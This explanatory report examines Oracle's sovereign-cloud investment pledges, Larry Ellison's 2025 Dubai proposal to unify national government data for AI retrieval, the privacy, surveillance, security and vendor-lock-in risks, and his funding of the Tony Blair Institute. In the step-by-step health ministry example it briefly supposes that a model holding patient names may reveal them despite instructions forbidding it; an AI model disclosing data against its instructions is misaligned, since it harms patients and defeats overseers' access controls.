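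The main burden on Malaysia is the power and water that data centres use. According to Mustaffa, the country's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, or about 50 times the computing load of the Nusajaya campus. Actual use is likely to be lower, since operators may reserve more electricity than they need to lock in the price. Many data centres also evaporate water for cooling, so they can compete with households for water during dry spells.

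In 2026 residents protested against a data centre complex at Johor's southern tip, the first protests of their kind in Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Oracle's share of data centre power and water use is unclear because it gave no figures in either the pledge or the training announcement. A chip in Kulai needs the same electricity whether it serves ByteDance or a Malaysian hospital, but when the customer is foreign, Malaysia's return is mainly investment, taxes and some jobs.

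### How the pledges compare

In 2025 Oracle made similar pledges in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. In its British announcement (Oracle, 2025), Oracle lists defence and healthcare among the sectors it will serve and says the money will help the government deliver its plans for AI. In the German announcement (Oracle, 2025), it says the investment will meet growing demand for sovereign cloud services in the public sector. The Dutch announcement (Oracle, 2025) includes "public organizations" as one group of users, alongside businesses and startups.

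| Country | Total | Period | Yearly average | Is government use a stated purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | More than $8 billion | 10 years | $0.8 billion | Indirectly, through a team for "sovereign operations" |
| Malaysia | More than $6.5 billion | Not stated | Cannot be calculated | No |
| UK | $5 billion | 5 years | $1 billion | Yes, including defence |
| Germany | $2 billion | 5 years | $0.4 billion | Yes |
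| Netherlands | $1 billion | 5 years | $0.2 billion | Only as one group of users |

Malaysia's total is larger than Britain's, although the British economy is roughly eight times the size. Oracle says less about government in its Malaysian pledge than in any of the others, so Malaysia would be unlikely to rank second if governments' desire for sovereignty decided where Oracle spent its money. Demand for rented AI chips explains the figure better. The comparison of totals is rough, because Oracle already had regions in the European countries and doesn't say how much of each total is for AI.

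Britain also got more specific terms than Malaysia. In September 2025 Oracle (2025) said it was adding AI capacity for the British government, its armed forces and NATO through a separate UK Sovereign Cloud. The data stay in Britain, and the operations and support staff are British citizens with security clearances, though the platform still belongs to an American company. Oracle's Malaysian pledge contains no such promise about staff.

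## Dubai, 2025: the proposal for one national database

Oracle's pledges to Japan, Malaysia and the European countries cover where its machines are located and who runs them. On 12 February 2025, Ellison told governments what to put on those machines. He was speaking by video link with Tony Blair at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, a yearly meeting of ministers and heads of government. When Blair asked what governments should do about AI, Ellison answered that "the first thing a country needs to do" is unify its data so that an AI model can use them, according to Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin in *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair*.

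### The argument for one database

The fullest quotations from the conversation are in Evans (2025), in *Oracle’s Larry Ellison on AI*, and in The Sociable's *Oracle’s Larry Ellison calls for a ‘single, unified data platform’* (2025). Ellison's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies train their models mainly on public data from the internet, which don't include a country's health records.
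2. A model therefore lacks the context to answer specific questions about that country.
3. The government has the missing data, but they sit in some 3,000 separate databases.
4. The government should therefore move all of them into one database that a model can read.
5. Because of privacy requirements, the data centres have to be in the country, and they have to be secure.

The first two steps are right. A model may already have a country's climate data, as Ellison said, but it can't predict a harvest without data on which crops are growing on which farms.

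The fourth step is the weakest. A model needs access to the records that bear on a question, but those records can stay in several databases if software can search them all. Ellison himself described such software at an Oracle conference that October. According to the transcript in *Oracle at AI World 2025* (2025), Oracle's database can index files a customer keeps in Amazon's cloud and make them available to a model. A single database makes it easier to match records about the same person and fix inconsistent formats, but a government could get much of that benefit by joining only the databases a particular task requires.

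Ellison supported the fifth step by comparing data centres to airports and ports, which are "not terribly useful" in someone else's country (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to 'unify all the national data'*). The comparison is loose, because an airport in Singapore can't serve a Malaysian town very well, but a data centre there can. If a ministry can't use that data centre, the reason is usually law or policy, which governments can change.

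### The records and the promised benefits

Ellison wanted the database to hold nearly all of a country's data. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Ellison Calls for Governments to Unify Data to Feed AI* (2025) lists health, agriculture, infrastructure, procurement and borders. For health, he asked for diagnostic data, electronic health records and genomic data (records of people's DNA). Genomic data are unusually sensitive because they reveal things about a person's relatives, and nobody can change their genome after a leak. He said the United Arab Emirates and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) were rich in data, though he called the NHS's data "fragmented".

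In return he promised earlier diagnosis, cheaper healthcare, better harvests and much less fraud. These benefits need different data. A ministry forecasting crops needs satellite images and farm maps, not medical records. Doctors designing a vaccine for one patient's cancer, another of Ellison's examples, need that patient's genome and tumour sample. Researchers need many patients' health records to learn which treatments work, but the state can keep those records separate from its other files.

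Fraud control is the best argument for joining records across ministries. A welfare office could find people who claim benefits in two places, or claims in the name of someone who has died. Ellison said governments could "eliminate almost all of the fraud", which is too strong, because if a clinic bills for a treatment that never happened, the unified database will contain the false bill. His evidence was the misspending that Elon Musk said he had found as head of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and Quiroz-Gutierrez calls those findings "supposed". Fraud control is also the most intrusive use of joined records, because it compares what people have told different parts of the state.

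### Retrieval and training

An AI model could use a national database through training or retrieval. In training, a company adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the records well. Traces of the records then remain in the weights and in every copy of the model, and nobody can reliably find or delete them. In retrieval, a program fetches the records relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. This doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps nothing afterwards, although the company running it may keep a log.

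Some reports said Ellison wanted the data used to train AI. The headline of Fanatical Futurist's *Oracle’s Ellison wants all the world’s data and DNA in one place* (2025) ends with "to train AI", and The Sociable describes the 3,000 databases as holding health data "to train AI models". Sherrer (2025), in *Ellison Thinks US Should Let Oracle AI Study All National Data*, writes that Ellison wants the US to upload its data "into an Oracle AI model".

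Ellison's words suggest that the model would retrieve the data to answer questions, rather than be trained on it. The World Governments Summit's account says the model needs the data "for context" and doesn't mention training. Evans quotes him telling governments to put the data in a database the model can consume "and then ask whatever question you like". He also said that countries generally wouldn't build their own models because of the cost, and that there would be only "a handful" in the world.

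Still, Ellison didn't rule out training in Dubai, and he uses the word loosely. At the October conference he first said that companies "need to train" models on more than public data, then rephrased this as making private data available to the models. Later he said more clearly that models "do not get trained on your private data", because the owners want to keep it private. In its slides for financial analysts, Oracle (2025) called this approach by its technical name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and defined it as adding data that the model did not have during training. A government that wants only retrieval should put that in the contract.

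Ellison expects models reasoning on private data to be "an even larger and more valuable business" than training on public data, according to Cloud Wars. Oracle tried the method first on its own customer records. It asked a model to predict which customers would buy another product in the next six months, and which product, then had the software email them references from similar customers. Ellison called the result amazing but did not say how many predictions came true.

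Ellison's health example is closer to what a government would do. Oracle built a program that looks up a patient's test results, the medical literature and the payer's rules, and proposes the best care that the payer will fund. He first said the NHS doesn't pay for Ozempic, a diabetes drug, and later that it does for patients above a certain weight. Rules like this change often, so it helps if the model can look up the current version. But a program built around reimbursement could leave out a better treatment that the payer won't cover, and a doctor may want to know about it.

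### A health ministry's question, step by step

A health ministry might want to know which districts have the highest share of diabetic patients with no eye test in the past two years. Diabetes can cause blindness, which early tests help prevent.

1. An official types the question. The system checks who is asking and what that person may see, which in this case should be district totals without names. The database has to enforce the limit before any records reach the model. A model that has the names may reveal them even if its instructions forbid it.
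2. The model turns the question into a database query. It has to decide which diagnosis codes count as diabetes and which appointments count as an eye test. If it leaves out a code, thousands of patients can drop out of the count without any error message.
3. The database runs the query and matches diagnoses to eye tests by patient number. Duplicate or missing numbers will distort the totals.
4. A second search looks for relevant documents, such as the national screening guidelines. The database stores each passage as a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, and returns the passages closest to the question. An out-of-date guideline may be just as close as the current one.
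5. The model receives the totals and the guidelines with the question and writes an answer. It may misread a figure or suggest a cause that the data don't support, so the official needs to see the query and the sources as well.

Errors in the records can matter more than errors by the model. Suppose a district has 40,000 diabetic patients, and 10,000 of them (25%) have no eye test on record. If 4,000 of them were tested by private opticians who don't report to the ministry, only 6,000 (15%) are untested. The ministry might then send a mobile clinic there when another district needs it more. A more capable model might flag the 25% figure as odd, but it couldn't supply the missing records.

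If the official then asks for the patients' names so that clinics can write to them, the system should require separate permission. Retrieval makes such rules possible. If a company had trained the model on the records instead, the ministry could not reliably give totals to one user and names to another, because both would use the same weights.

### How it fits the sovereign cloud

Retrieval sends records to wherever the model runs. If the database is in Kuala Lumpur and the model is in Texas, every question sends some Malaysian records to Texas. A government that wants to keep its data in the country therefore has to run the model there too. Oracle's slides list models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta in its cloud, but a ministry would have to check which of them run in its own region. An air-gapped region needs a model installed inside it.

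Ellison's two proposals are fairly compatible if the database and the model are both in the country. Local hosting can limit foreign access, although American law may still apply to data that Oracle controls. Local hosting does not limit what the state does with its citizens' records.

The five questions of control are mostly about outsiders. A national database raises a sixth question about which officials may read a person's records, for what purpose, and who checks on them. An Isolated Region offers the most protection against foreign governments, but it may also make it hardest for a court or a journalist to learn what officials are looking up. In Dubai, Ellison talked about privacy as a matter of location and security, and he does not seem to have proposed any limits on officials.

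The 3,000 databases that Ellison complains about give people some protection. An official who wants to combine someone's medical, tax and travel records usually has to ask several agencies, and any of them can refuse. That is often inefficient, but it makes it harder to build a file on someone without a good reason.

### The "best behavior" remark

People who worry about surveillance often quote remarks Ellison made five months before Dubai, at Oracle's meeting for financial analysts on 12 September 2024 (Oracle, 2024). In a question-and-answer session, he predicted that AI would analyse footage from security cameras, doorbells, cars and police officers' body cameras. He said that every police officer would be supervised at all times and that AI would report any problem "to the appropriate person" (Fortune, 2025). He added that "citizens will be on their best behavior" because of the constant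 recording and reporting. Fortune (2024) asked Oracle to clarify the remark and got no reply.

In context, the remark is partly about restraining the police, which many people would welcome. But Ellison extended it to everyone, and he seemed to see the effect on citizens as a benefit. Naked Capitalism's *Larry Ellison’s Dark Vision for OUR Future* (2025) treats the cameras and the national database as parts of one plan for control. That goes further than the evidence, since Ellison discussed video in September and government records in Dubai. But the worry is reasonable, because a government with both systems could connect a face on the street to a medical or tax file in seconds.

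Defenders of a unified database can reply that law and design can restrict its use. A state can require a stated purpose for each search, keep logs that officials can't alter, and let an independent regulator punish misuse. Others besides Oracle also make a good case for joining health records. *Uniting the UK's Health Data* (2025), a report in the evidence of Britain's Covid-19 inquiry, argues that combining data from several sources can improve patients' diagnosis and treatment and help the NHS run better. This supports joining health records to one another, but not adding border or procurement records. A later government would also inherit the database and could weaken the legal safeguards.

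### Theft and dependence on Oracle

Putting all the data in one place also gives thieves a better target. Quiroz-Gutierrez raises this objection and mentions the hackers linked to the Chinese government who broke into the US Treasury in 2024. The National (2025) reports that a Russian criminal group stole NHS patient data in a June 2024 ransomware attack that disrupted more than 3,000 hospitals and doctors' surgeries.

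Ellison's answer was better security, especially an end to passwords. Kumar (2025), in *WGS 2025*, quotes him as saying that 2025 would be "the last year" anyone logged into an Oracle system with a password, because the computer would recognise the user's face, voice or fingerprint. In October he still listed biometric logins as something Oracle was working on. Such logins would stop thieves from using stolen passwords, but they wouldn't stop a corrupt official with a valid login or an attacker who found a flaw in the software.

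A better reply is that 3,000 old databases aren't safe either. The criminals in the NHS case attacked a pathology provider, one part of a fragmented system, and still disrupted thousands of sites. A state that moved its records to one well-defended system would probably suffer fewer thefts, but the worst possible theft would be far bigger, so genomic data, whose loss does permanent harm, should probably stay separate.

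The objection that a country would depend on one supplier is harder to answer. In 2024 Ellison cited Rwanda as a success for Oracle's rural internet work, but three years earlier the country had issued a tender to replace Oracle's databases. Rwanda complained of "a very high cost for support and licensing", Geoghegan and colleagues report. If every ministry's programs relied on one Oracle database, replacing it would be a much larger job, and Oracle could take that into account when setting its price.

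Oracle does let customers choose among several companies' models and reach data held in other clouds. This makes it easier to switch models, but not to replace the underlying database.

Oracle has an obvious interest in the proposal because it sells databases. In June 2025, Safra Catz told investors that Oracle's customers could "bring all their data together" and make it available to language models, according to AllMind's *Q4 2025 Oracle Corp Earnings Call* (2025). Ellison made much the same sales pitch to countries in Dubai, though that doesn't make his advice wrong. Pascal Soriot, the head of the drug company AstraZeneca, also complained about fragmented health data at the summit, according to Arab News' *Governments need centralized AI centers with accurate data for better public services* (2025). But drug companies would benefit from joined records too, so the British health report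 is better support for the proposal than Soriot's complaint.

### Ellison's funding of Blair's institute

Ellison's interviewer in Dubai was Tony Blair. The Larry Ellison Foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million to the Tony Blair Institute since 2021, according to Geoghegan and colleagues. Naked Capitalism quotes a breakdown from the Daily Mail: £36 million in 2022, £43 million in 2023 and £178 million set aside for governance work in Africa. The 2023 payment equals more than a third of the institute's turnover that year. Neither man mentioned the funding on stage, according to Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair's Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine* (2025), another version of the investigation by Geoghegan and colleagues.

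The institute denies that the money buys influence. It says that it and Oracle are "two separate entities", that it does not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology company, and that it stays out of its client governments' purchasing. Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, said there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced". Blair takes no salary from the institute.

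The reporters interviewed 29 current and former staff, most of them anonymously. Some described joint retreats with Oracle and said they had felt pressure to promote its technology. One said Kenyan officials had heard so many Oracle pitches that they spoke sarcastically of "Uncle Larry". The reporters do not suggest that anyone broke the law. Former employees may have grievances, but some of the evidence is public. In August 2024 the institute published a paper that found "good reasons" to build new NHS records on an existing Oracle system and called a rival system from Palantir, an American data company, "a controversial option". Two weeks after Dubai, it published a report calling Britain's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose", which is very close to what Ellison had said on stage.

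None of this proves that the money changed the institute's advice. Blair seems to believe in AI, and might have recommended linked records even without Ellison's support. But the August paper is hard to reconcile with the institute's claim that it doesn't advocate for any provider. A government that takes its advice on data should get a second opinion from someone Ellison doesn't fund.

The institute's influence on British policy is easier to show than any gain for Oracle. In May 2024 the institute proposed a single point of access to NHS data, hosted outside the NHS but under government control. The Labour government put both ideas into its ten-year health plan and chose Wellcome, a medical research charity, as the host.
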